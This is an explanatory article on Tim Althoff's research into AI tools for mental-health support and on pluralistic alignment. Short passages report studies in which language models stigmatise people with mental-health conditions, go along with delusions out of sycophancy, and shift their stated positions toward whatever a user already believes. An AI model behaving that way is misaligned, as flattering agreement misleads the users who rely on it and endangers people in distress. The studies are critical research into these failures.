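# Tim Althoff: human-centered AI for mental health and pluralistic alignment

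## Who is Tim Althoff, and how has he measured supportive conversation?

Tim Althoff is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies human behavior and health using large datasets, from text messages to step counts. According to the University of Washington's *Tim Althoff* profile, he earned bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Kaiserslautern in Germany, then a second master's and a doctorate at Stanford, where he worked with Jure Leskovec. His dissertation, *Data Science for Human Well-being*, won the SIGKDD Dissertation Award in 2019. He directs the Behavioral Data Science Group, which works on mental health, misinformation, scientific reproducibility and public health, according to his University of Washington homepage. He is now an associate professor, according to the Garvey Institute for Brain Health Solutions' *New faculty to focus on digital innovation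 and artificial intelligence* (2025), and is helping to build simulated patients for trainee clinicians to practice on.

Althoff comes up in debates on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value, because he co-wrote *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi led the twelve-author paper, which is about serving people whose values differ. Althoff's own group also builds language-model tools for people in distress, and the choice of what counts as a good answer can affect them.

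A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. After this first stage it is called a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then rewarded for answers that the second model scores highly.

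Althoff's work on supportive conversation began before any of this was common, with word counts and fairly simple statistics.

### Crisis counseling by text message

In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) used records from a nonprofit that offers free crisis support by SMS. Between November 2013 and November 2014, 408 trained counselors and the people who texted them exchanged 3.2 million messages in 80,885 conversations. Afterwards the service asked each texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Texters answered after 15,555 conversations (19.2%), and the analysis uses only those. Althoff and his colleagues counted "better" as a success and "same" or "worse" as a failure.

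Althoff and his coauthors compared counselors rather than single conversations, because even a very good counselor has some conversations that nothing could rescue, but skill should show over many. They found 113 counselors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages. The forty with the highest success rates (66.3% to 85.5%) became the "more successful" group and the forty with the lowest (42.1% to 58.6%) the "less successful" one. The more successful group does not seem to have simply taken easier cases. Both groups faced much the same mix of problems and took the next texter in the queue about equally often (60.1% and 60.3% of the time). The more successful counselors also did better on every kind of problem.

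One difference was that successful counselors changed their language more when a conversation was going badly. To measure this, Althoff and his co-authors split each conversation into five equal parts and turned the counselors' words in each part into a vector, giving rare words more weight than common ones. For each group of counselors, they then measured the distance between the vectors for conversations that ended well and those that ended badly. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first fifth. After that, the distance grew for both, but much more for the successful counselors, which suggests that they noticed trouble and tried something else.

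Texters often open with very little, and a short first account of the problem was associated with a worse outcome. Because many texters begin in nearly the same words, Althoff and his coauthors grouped similar openings into 589 clusters to make a fairer comparison of counselors' replies. Successful counselors wrote more (15.8 words on average against 11.8). They were three times as likely to use a check question, which reflects the situation back without adding opinion or advice, as in "that sounds like..." (12.6% of replies against 4.1%). They also thanked the texter more often, hedged more, and more often asked about suicidal thoughts this early (13.5% against 10.3%). Expressions of surprise made no significant difference.

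The same data are evidence against turning that list into a script. Successful counselors' replies had fewer near-duplicates elsewhere in the records than those of less successful counselors, and they reused less of the texter's wording.

To study how whole conversations progress, Althoff and his coauthors used a hidden Markov model, which treats each message as the product of an unobserved stage with its own typical vocabulary. Their model allowed conversations to move only forward through the stages and kept separate vocabularies for counselor and texter. They did not label the stages in advance, but with five stages the model produced an order that matches counseling guidelines: introductions, problem introduction, problem exploration, problem solving (where counselors write words like "hobbies", "music" and "distract") and wrap-up. Among conversations of 40 to 60 messages, successful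 counselors got through the problem introduction sooner and spent more of their messages on problem solving.

The texters' language shifted as well. Over a conversation they wrote less about the past and more about the future, and the shift was larger where they later reported feeling better. Those texters also wrote less about themselves relative to other people, and their tone became more positive. To see whether counselors might bring this about, the authors asked how much likelier a texter is to use a type of word, $m$, right after the counselor has used it:

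$$C^m = P(\text{reply contains } m \mid \text{message contains } m) - P(\text{reply contains } m)$$

For words about the future, words about other people and positive words alike, the difference was above zero, at around 4 to 5%.

This is the closest the study comes to a causal finding, and Althoff and colleagues wrote only that the counselor "might be able to" induce the change. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether the counselor caused it. A texter may start writing about the future because they already feel better. Texters weren't randomly assigned to counselors, and those who reached the successful counselors wrote slightly longer openings (12.1 words against 10.7), so some of their conversations may have been easier from the first message. Four in five conversations have no recorded outcome. A counselor with a true success rate of 60% would routinely score 12 percentage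 points above or below that over 16 rated conversations, the minimum for inclusion, so a few of the forty "less successful" counselors were probably just unlucky. Testing whether check questions help would require randomly assigning counselors to use them.

The counselors' habits only weakly predict whether a single conversation will go well. The researchers trained a classifier on the first 80% of each conversation and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good conversation above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Using the counselors' habits alone, the classifier scored 0.606. Adding the words and word pairs used by both sides raised the score to 0.708.

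### A score for empathy

Trained counselors are scarce, and millions of people turn to online platforms such as TalkLife, where untrained volunteers (peer supporters) reply to people asking for help (support seekers). *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020), which Althoff co-wrote, introduced EPITOME, a framework for measuring empathy in those replies. EPITOME measures expressed empathy, meaning empathy visible in the text of the reply, which may differ from the empathy a seeker feels on reading it. The researchers did not collect seekers' own ratings, which are hard to get and ethically risky in so sensitive a setting. They relied instead on psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes.

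EPITOME scores three things in a reply, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong), for a total between 0 and 6. The sample phrases below all reply to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses the supporter's own warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
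| Interpretation | Shows an understanding of what the seeker feels or is going through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Suppose a peer supporter writes, "This must be terrifying. What happened?" The first sentence scores 2 for interpretation because it names a specific feeling. The question scores 1 for exploration because it is generic. The supporter expresses no emotion of their own, so the reply scores 0 for emotional reaction, for a total of 3 out of 6. Advice alone does not count as empathy in this scheme, so "Try talking to friends" scores 0 even if it is sensible.

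The team trained eight crowdworkers by phone and with feedback on practice posts. The crowdworkers then scored 10,143 post-reply pairs from TalkLife and mental health forums on Reddit, and highlighted the words that justified each score. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Earlier work on face-to-face therapy had reached about 0.60.

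The team then trained a classifier on these scores, using two copies of the language model RoBERTa, one for the post and one for the reply. On TalkLife it gave the right level 80% of the time for emotional reactions, 87.5% for interpretations and 87% for explorations. Those figures somewhat overstate its performance. About 78% of the TalkLife replies contain no interpretation, so a program that always answered "none" would be right about 78% of the time on that mechanism. On macro-F1, a stricter measure that gives the three levels equal weight, the classifier scored 67.5 out of 100 for interpretations. Its mistakes included rating "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation.

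The classifier could score far more text than any team of people, so Althoff and his coauthors ran it on 235,000 TalkLife interactions. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6. Supporters did not improve with practice. Over three years, the emotional reactions in their replies fell by 36%, while interpretations and explorations stayed about level. The decline remained after accounting for users joining and leaving. Seekers were 79% more likely to follow a supporter within a day if the reply scored at least 1 than if it scored 0.

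As with the crisis counselors, these are correlations, and people who write warm replies may be easier to like for other reasons. A high score also does not always mean a pleased reader, since replies with strong explorations drew 47% more answers but 44% fewer likes than replies with none. Still, supporters' average scores are low and do not rise with experience, which is a fair reason to give them feedback. In a very small demonstration, three people who received feedback from the classifier raised their scores from 0.8 to 3.0. The group later built HAILEY, a writing assistant for peer supporters, on the same idea.

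In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) compared 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets, including EPITOME's three, that researchers use to model empathy or related concepts. They rated how finely each task defines empathy and how directly its labels match the definition. They then trained a model on one task and trained it further on another to see whether the first round helped. It rarely improved performance on the second task and often reduced it. The two ratings predicted the outcome better than the size of the datasets or the similarity of their texts, which the researchers take as evidence that vague definitions cause practical problems. They credit EPITOME with separating the emotional side of empathy from the cognitive side, but they class its labels as an "abstraction" because an outside reader rates each side only as none, weak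 or strong.

The criticism seems fair but limited. A score of 2 for interpretation can mean either that the supporter named the seeker's feeling or that they described a similar experience of their own, and a counselor would want to distinguish the two. The evidence from transfer is more indirect, because a label can measure something real without helping a model learn a different label. Lahnala and colleagues also sorted the tasks into types by discussion among themselves, which they admit is hard to reproduce. The more serious gap for Althoff's purposes is probably that the score doesn't directly measure how the seeker feels, which his team pointed out in 2020.

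### Can language models read the other half of the data?

Much of Althoff's research uses numerical data, such as steps, sleep and heart rate, rather than text. A language model that gives health advice would have to interpret time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. In *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series*, Merrill, Tan and colleagues (2024), with Althoff as senior author, tested whether models could do this without being trained for it. They had GPT-4 generate 8,700 scenarios, each with a short program that produces a matching series, and gave the models three tasks.

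The first was to pick which of four descriptions explains a given series. Random guessing would score 25%. People with data science experience scored 66.1%, and the best models scored about a third.

The second task was to answer multiple-choice questions. When a question concerned a single series, models scored between 78% and 93% whether or not they received the series, so the questions tested general knowledge and the researchers set them aside. Questions that compared two series were harder. People got 67% and most models stayed near chance. GPT-4 got 52.7% with the series and 51.3% without them. GPT-4 had also written the questions. When the researchers added wrong answers that closely resembled the right ones, its score dropped to 28.4%, while people got 61.7%.

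In the third task, GPT-4 had to forecast the rest of a series from its first 80% and a text description that sometimes revealed what would happen next. The description improved only 1,040 of 2,000 forecasts, and the results were not clearly better than repeating the median of the past values.

One way around the problem is to have the model write code and let the computer do the arithmetic. Two months later, a Google team that also included Althoff reported that an agent of this kind answered 84% of factual questions about wearable data correctly (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024, *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*). The questions, such as "How many times have I done yoga?", were about synthetic users' data and tested calculation more than interpretation.

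Code is only part of the answer. In *HEARTS*, a benchmark from outside Althoff's group, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a Python environment and 110 tasks on real health data. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.69 out of 1. It scored 0.94 on computing statistics but 0.50 on locating an event in a signal, and 0.39 on following a patient's health across several visits, which is worse than a naive baseline. Specialized models did far better on the 32 tasks where a comparison was possible. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) similarly found that models pick up surface patterns but do poorly on harder reasoning, such as spotting anomalies. Stronger general models have come out since these tests, but they may not have closed the gap, because models' scores on *HEARTS* had no meaningful linear relation to their general ability as measured by a standard index.

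In more recent work with colleagues at Google Research, Althoff has trained separate models on the sensor data itself. For *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) paired wearable recordings from about 103,000 people with automatically written descriptions. On recognizing which of 20 activities a recording showed, SensorLM had an AUROC of 0.84, while two general language models scored 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. Detecting self-reported anxiety was harder. Even with labeled examples to learn from, versions of SensorLM had an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68.

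In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to five million people with a model called SensorFM. It beat models built on hand-designed features on 34 of 35 health prediction tasks. It beat models that used only demographic facts, such as age, on 24 of 30, so on some tasks those facts predict nearly as well as wearable data. The team then connected SensorFM to a language-model health agent and had four clinicians rate its summaries for 31 real people. The clinicians judged the summaries more personal, more relevant and safer when the agent used SensorFM's predictions than when it used the raw wearable data directly.

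## Can language models help people give and find emotional support?

TalkLife's volunteers do not become more empathic with practice, so Althoff's group has built tools that give feedback while a person is writing. The first, HAILEY, helps peer supporters. Later tools help people question their own negative thoughts or rehearse a difficult conversation.

### Suggestions for peer supporters

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) introduced HAILEY, which suggests changes to a supporter's reply before the supporter sends it. If a support seeker posts, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day," and the supporter drafts, "Don't worry! I'm there for you," HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking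 to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept a suggestion with a click, reword it, ask for others or ignore it.

The suggestions come from an improved version of PARTNER, a rewriting model that Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) described in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. PARTNER reads the seeker's post and two sentences of the reply at a time. It then either stops or chooses where to insert or replace a sentence and writes the new one. During training, the reward for each edit was a weighted sum of four parts. One part was the change in empathy, $f_e(\hat{R}) - f_e(R)$, where $R$ is the original reply, $\hat{R}$ is the edited one and $f_e$ is the 0-to-6 score from the EPITOME classifier. The other three rewarded fluent text, sentences that fit the rest of the reply, and replies specific to the post.

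To test HAILEY, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife users, gave them all a short lesson on empathy and asked each to answer ten existing posts. They randomly gave 139 people access to HAILEY, while the other 161 wrote alone. Replies scored an average of 1.77 out of 6 for empathy in the group with HAILEY and 1.48 in the group without it, a gain of 19.6%.

But that score came from the same classifier that had rewarded PARTNER during training, so some of the gain may reflect wording that the classifier scores highly but readers don't find more empathic. Better evidence comes from 50 other TalkLife users, who compared pairs of replies to the same post. They judged the AI-assisted reply more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unassisted one 37.4% of the time, and called the rest equal. Leaving out the ties, they chose the AI-assisted reply about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest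 improvement. The classifier's scores and the human ratings also differed for a second version of the tool, which showed 30 people their empathy score without suggesting any rewording.

Even the unassisted group's replies scored 0.37 higher than the original TalkLife replies to the same posts, which averaged 1.11. That difference is larger than the 0.29 that HAILEY added. The lesson may have improved the unassisted group's replies, or the study may have attracted unusually caring volunteers.

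HAILEY seems to help most when supporters find replying hard. Among the 91 participants who said they did, the score was 38.9% higher with HAILEY, compared with 11.9% higher for everyone else. This comparison is shaky because participants were asked about difficulty only after they had finished writing, and having HAILEY may have changed their answers. A safer comparison uses the experience they reported beforehand. The score was 33.7% higher with HAILEY among the 95 people who had no experience of online peer support, and 12.5% higher among the more experienced. Few people relied heavily on HAILEY; 2.6% consulted it for every post and used its suggestions, while 22.4% never consulted it.

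The trial measured only expressed empathy. The researchers didn't ask the original seekers how the replies made them feel, and they didn't measure clinical outcomes. They also removed posts about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage, although their keyword filter missed a post that had spaces between the letters of "cut".

### Reframing negative thoughts

Most people have no peer supporter available in the middle of the night. Cognitive reframing is a therapy exercise they can do alone, in which they identify the distortion in a negative thought (a "thinking trap") and write a more balanced thought. It is hard to do well without help, especially for someone who is upset.

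In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) first asked what makes a good reframe. Mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students wrote 600 examples. To reframe each new thought, the system retrieved the five most similar examples and gave them to the language model GPT-3 as a guide. The team then ran the system for a month with 2,067 visitors to Mental Health America's website, which offers self-help tools.

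Visitors saw several reframes of their own thought that differed in one quality, such as empathy or positivity, and picked the best. They chose highly empathic reframes more often than less empathic ones (39.7% vs. 25.5%) and specific reframes more often than generic ones (39.2% vs. 27.4%). They chose very positive reframes less often (29.6% vs. 38.3%). A very positive reframe such as "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" is hard to believe for someone who has just lost a programming contest, and it is likely to end in disappointment.

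When visitors instead rated a single reframe, the helpful ones were specific, suggested something to do or addressed the thinking trap; empathy was not among these qualities. So people may not pick the reframe that helps them most, which matters for any system that learns from their choices.

Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, built the full exercise around this model. Their example is a PhD student who thinks, "I'll never complete my PhD." The student describes what happened ("My research project failed") and rates their stress 9 out of 10. The system then ranks the likely thinking traps, giving 70% to catastrophizing (imagining the worst case), 23% to fortune telling (predicting the future) and 7% to overgeneralizing. The student selects catastrophizing, and the system offers three reframes.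 In one, the student admits to imagining the worst and adds, "I can use this experience for my future projects." The student can edit this, write something else, or ask for a version that is closer to their situation, more supportive or clearer about next steps.

Of the 43,347 visitors who agreed to take part, 15,531 finished the outcome survey, and the main results come from 1,922 of those. After the exercise, 67.6% reported a less intense emotion, 24.6% reported no change and 7.8% felt worse. About 65.7% agreed that the reframe had helped them deal with the thought.

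These figures are encouraging but don't establish that the tool caused the improvement, because no group went without it. Strong emotions often fade in a few minutes anyway, and writing the thought down may help by itself. People who started above 7 out of 10 improved more than twice as much as the others (2.13 points against 0.95), as one would expect if intense feelings were fading on their own, yet they rated their reframes as less helpful. Nearly two thirds of people gave up before the survey, and they may have had a worse time than those who stayed.

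The randomized parts of the study compared versions of the tool with each other:

| What a random half received | Outcome | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to request more specific suggestions | Drop in emotion, in points | 2.19 | 1.77 |
| Question about the situation | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 3.22 |
| Question about the emotion | How far they believed the reframe, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 3.87 |
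| Simpler, more casual suggestions, ages 13 to 14 | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 2.77 |
| Simpler, more casual suggestions, ages 15 to 17 | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.76 |

Asking about emotions backfired, perhaps because people expected the model to use their answers and it didn't. Explanations of the thinking traps made no significant difference, although users said they liked them. The first result in the table is less certain than it looks, because the team tested five outcomes and only one improved. Its p-value of 0.019 would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests.

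The tool worked less well for people aged 17 or under, who rated its helpfulness 2.87 on average, against 3.19 overall. Men (2.95) and people struggling with loneliness (2.74) or hopelessness (2.66) also found it less helpful, as did people with a middle-school education, though many of them were young. Participants aged 13 to 17 wrote in simpler language than older ones, so the team had GPT-3 rewrite its suggestions for a fifth grader and make them more casual. Helpfulness ratings rose by 14.4% among 148 participants aged 13 to 14 and by 15.6% among 174 aged 15 to 17, which brought both groups close to the overall average. Adults' ratings did not change significantly, and some adults disliked the casual tone.

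Participants flagged only 0.65% of the suggestions as inappropriate. A few dozen of those repeated the person's harshest words back to them, as in "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best."

### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

Some distress comes from dreading a conversation, such as asking a boss for a raise. *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents a training system that lets people rehearse such conversations with GPT-4 playing the other person. The system teaches DEAR MAN, a set of skills from dialectical behavior therapy: describe the facts, express feelings, assert a request, reinforce the benefits and negotiate, while staying mindful and confident. It can suggest which skill to use next, rate each message and propose improvements.

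The researchers recruited 86 people online and gave them all the standard DEAR MAN worksheet. They randomly assigned some to practice with the simulated partner alone and the rest to practice with feedback as well. Skill rose by 17.6% with feedback and by 0.1% without it. Confidence rose by 43.6% with feedback and 16.9% without, and fear of the conversation fell by 40.8% with feedback and 25.1% without. Worry fell by 30.9% with feedback and 26.9% without, so most of that benefit seems to have come from practice.

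Participants then had a harder conversation that they had not rehearsed. Those who had received feedback used the skills better than in their first conversation, before training, though the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049). Their confidence and feelings about this new situation had not significantly improved, so a person who wants to feel calmer about a particular conversation probably needs to rehearse that one.

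IMBUE has the same weakness as HAILEY, because the model that gave the feedback also scored the skill. People in the feedback group could also revise their messages, so they got extra practice along with the advice. All of this happened within about an hour, so nobody knows whether the skill lasts or whether the real conversations went any better.

### Assist or replace?

Althoff and his coauthors have consistently presented these tools as help for people who give or seek support, not as replacements for human care. In the HAILEY paper, Sharma and colleagues argued that AI in such a risky setting is best used to augment human skill, because a supporter can reject a harmful suggestion before anyone in distress reads it. A model that makes a volunteer's message warmer could also help a scammer manipulate people.

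The reframing tool is harder to reconcile with this position, since no human checks its suggestions before a distressed person sees them. The best defense is that many of its users have no therapist to replace. In the United States, only 48% of people who need mental health care receive it, according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). The tool also does much less than a therapist. It follows a fixed exercise, and the user chooses the final wording.

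A general chatbot acting as a therapist has no such structure. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024, with Althoff as senior author) compared four models with human therapists. The benchmark was 259 therapy transcripts that experts had already labeled as high or low quality. The transcripts were of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a client's own reasons to change. The models replied within real transcripts and also held full conversations with clients simulated by GPT-4. A classifier then labeled what each reply did, such as reflecting an emotion or proposing a solution.

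The models rushed to solve clients' problems. GPT-4 did this 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist, and much more often than therapists did even in low-quality sessions. When clients shared negative emotions, three of the four models offered more solutions than human therapists did. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also asked fewer questions about clients' experiences and feelings. But all four models reflected clients' needs and strengths back to them more often than even the good therapists did.

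Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often resemble low-quality therapy, but their totals are more mixed. Across all the comparisons, GPT-3.5 behaved more like the low-quality therapists than the high-quality ones (37.6% against 28.7%), while the other three models behaved slightly more like the high-quality ones. The study also counted how often the models used each behavior but didn't judge how skillfully they used it, and its classifier scored only 57.7 out of 100 on macro-F1 for therapist behavior.

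The team suggests that models lean towards problem-solving because RLHF rewards answers that seem helpful right away, often to raters with no clinical training, whereas good therapy may require holding advice back. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after RLHF. Telling GPT-4 to focus less on solutions reduced its problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. The other models followed such instructions less reliably, and a person in distress is unlikely to know which instructions to give.

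Moore and colleagues studied more dangerous failures. They reviewed ten guideline documents and manuals for therapists, then tested models such as GPT-4o against some of the standards in them, including not stigmatizing clients and not going along with delusions. The models, including larger and newer ones, expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, probably because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers concluded that language models should not replace therapists, but saw promise in supporting roles, such as playing patients for trainees.

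Both studies tested models several generations older than those now in use, so the exact failures may have changed. Moore and colleagues also argued that the bond between therapist and client depends on the therapist being a person, with an identity and something at stake. Better models would not resolve that objection. If they are right, there is reason to doubt chatbot therapy, but much less reason to doubt a reframing exercise, which was never meant to provide that bond.

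The main evidence for direct chatbot care is a randomized trial of Therabot, a language model that Heinz and colleagues trained on curated mental health dialogues. Over four weeks, people who used Therabot improved more on several common conditions than people on a waiting list. Moore and colleagues, who knew of no other such trial, pointed out that it took place in a protected setting. The Therabot team screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message to correct unsafe or false advice.

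These findings are compatible because Moore and colleagues held chatbots to the standard of good clinical practice, while the Therabot trial compared one with no treatment. For someone with moderate anxiety and no access to a therapist, no treatment is the relevant comparison, and a carefully supervised chatbot may well be better. The same chatbot could be dangerous for someone with psychosis, and the trial didn't test its safety for them because it excluded people with psychosis. The case against replacing humans is therefore strong for people at high risk but weaker for everyone else, and a blanket rule against direct chatbot care could leave some people without any care.

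### How well does the field test these tools?

Weak testing is common in this field. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers from the main archive of language-processing research. Althoff was one of the review's 16 authors. Half of the papers relied only on automatic metrics, such as accuracy or word overlap with a reference answer. Just over half had no human evaluation (52% in the review's table, 54% in its text), and 36% did not discuss the limits of their evaluation.

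Arnaout and colleagues propose judging a tool on its validity (whether it does what it should), reliability (whether it does so consistently across times and populations), implementation (whether it works in everyday use), and maintenance (whether it stays safe and useful as conditions change). They expect more evidence as a tool gets closer to use with patients. An early prototype might need only technical tests, while a tool that treats people should show therapeutic benefit and safety, ideally in a randomized trial. In a random sample of 60 of the papers, 68% were at the exploratory stage, 32% had reached validation with people, and none had reached deployment.

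One of their case studies is the group's own reframing tool, which more than 160,000 people have used. They credit it with measurable benefits and consistent effects, and take the low rate of flagged suggestions as confirmation that its safety filters work. These conclusions seem generous, because the evidence of benefit comes mostly from before-and-after ratings, the effects differed by age and gender, and users can flag only the problems they notice. To meet the paper's own standard for a treatment, the tool would need a trial that compares it with a plain worksheet or no tool and measures symptoms weeks later.

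## What does it mean for a language model to be pluralistic?

Users of the reframing tool could ask for a suggestion that was more supportive or clearer about next steps, so the designers did not have to pick one wording for everyone. Designers of general-purpose language models serve far more people, who often disagree about right and wrong. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines several ways a model could handle that disagreement well. Althoff is the eleventh of its twelve authors.

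They mainly criticize RLHF for implicitly fitting a model to the average human preference and so treating disagreement as noise. Suppose half of the raters want blunt answers and half want gentle ones. Pooling the ratings makes the two styles look about equally good, although hardly anyone is indifferent between them, and loses the information about who wants which.

Sorensen and colleagues give other reasons for pluralism. People want to customize models, within limits. One model now does many jobs for many kinds of people, so a single averaged score is a poor measure of how well it serves them. Exposure to different ideas improves deliberation, and many societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake. A customizable model must be able to adopt a user's perspective, while a model that helps people deliberate must show them perspectives they don't hold. Because these goals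 require different behavior, the paper offers three definitions.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates the definitions with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In the hypothetical city, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access.

| Form of pluralism | Ideal output |
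|---|---|
| Overton | One answer that explains all three positions |
| Steerable, with an instruction to prioritize access for people with limited mobility | An answer that follows from this priority, perhaps an expansion with exemptions for disabled drivers |
| Distributional | One position at a time; in 100 separate answers, about 50 for broad expansion, 30 for exemptions and 20 for no change |

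### Overton pluralism

In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term to questions with no single established answer. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people, across backgrounds, would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. For a question $x$, the window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model $M$ is Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$. Such a model gives every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones, either as a list or in one response that combines them.

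This suits advice, because a confident, one-sided answer can sway the person who asked. To measure it, researchers could survey people, group their answers, remove the unreasonable ones and check which of the rest appear in the model's response. Wu and Bodhwani add that a good score needs two parts. Coverage is the share of human-supported views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that have human support. If people hold three views on car-free streets, and a model gives all three plus a fourth that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/3 but its validity is 3/4. If only coverage counted, a model could raise its score by listing more views, whether or not anyone held them.

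The hard part is deciding which answers are reasonable. A model with too wide a window creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as a serious rival to a well-supported one, while too narrow a window excludes legitimate minority views. The definition makes false balance more likely than necessary because an answer can qualify through popularity alone. Taken literally, it could admit a factual mistake that a third of the public believes. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, such as safety rules, and suggest that models state how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that models have difficulty doing this.

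Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that a list of anonymous opinions hides differences in people's duties and power, such as those between a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate in a hospital. They propose that the model attach each view to a role and show how the roles relate, but they have not yet tested this. The approach seems useful for decisions inside institutions, though somebody still has to choose which roles to include. It would help less with a question such as whether God exists, where most people don't speak from a role.

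Of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's stricter criteria, only four address Overton pluralism. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Sorensen coauthored, measures it most directly. The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other participants' answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented their view. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints its responses cover.

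On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. A second score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. About 66% of participants held one of the two viewpoints o4-mini covered, so its weighted score was 0.66.

The models averaged 0.39 out of 1 across all 60 questions. The score rises to only 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it.

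The unweighted scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Only about 60 people answered each question, and the method sometimes split them into very small groups. On gay conversion therapy it produced 13 viewpoints. Judging by the published shares, at least 11 of these were held by one person each, too few to count as a significant part of the population. The weighted scores avoid most of this problem but are still poor, averaging 0.48. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that larger groups may give noisier ratings, since people who hold the same view don't always agree on whether a response represents it.

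They also compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality), but with only seven models and 15 questions, this is weak evidence of a trade-off. For three newer models, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions instead of collecting new ones. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the older o4-mini, so a more capable model does not seem to automatically cover more viewpoints.

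*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that all three definitions judge a model's outputs as a set and miss what happens in a single conversation. Users often reveal what they think before they ask, so a model could agree with a supporter of car-free streets in one chat and with an opponent in the next. Its outputs would look diverse overall, yet neither person would meet a different view. The paper calls for models to mark the limits of any view, point out disagreement, and change position only for good reasons, not under pressure. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift toward the user's view and scored low on changing position for good reasons.

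The criticism is stronger against the tests for Overton pluralism than against its definition. The definition applies to every query, including one in which the user states an opinion, so a model that merely agreed with the user would fail it. But a benchmark with only neutral questions would not detect the failure. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* supports this worry. It compares models' open-ended answers with claims from real crowd discussions, and coverage of those claims fell when the user's belief was known. Distributional pluralism is more vulnerable to the criticism, because a model that mirrors each user would match the population almost perfectly.

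### Steerable pluralism

Here the model receives a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a value, a culture or a school of philosophy. The model is steerably pluralistic for a set of attributes $A$ if, for every $a$ in $A$, the response $M(x, a)$ faithfully reflects $a$, meaning it is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. People can judge this directly, or researchers can train a separate model to score how well a response reflects each attribute.

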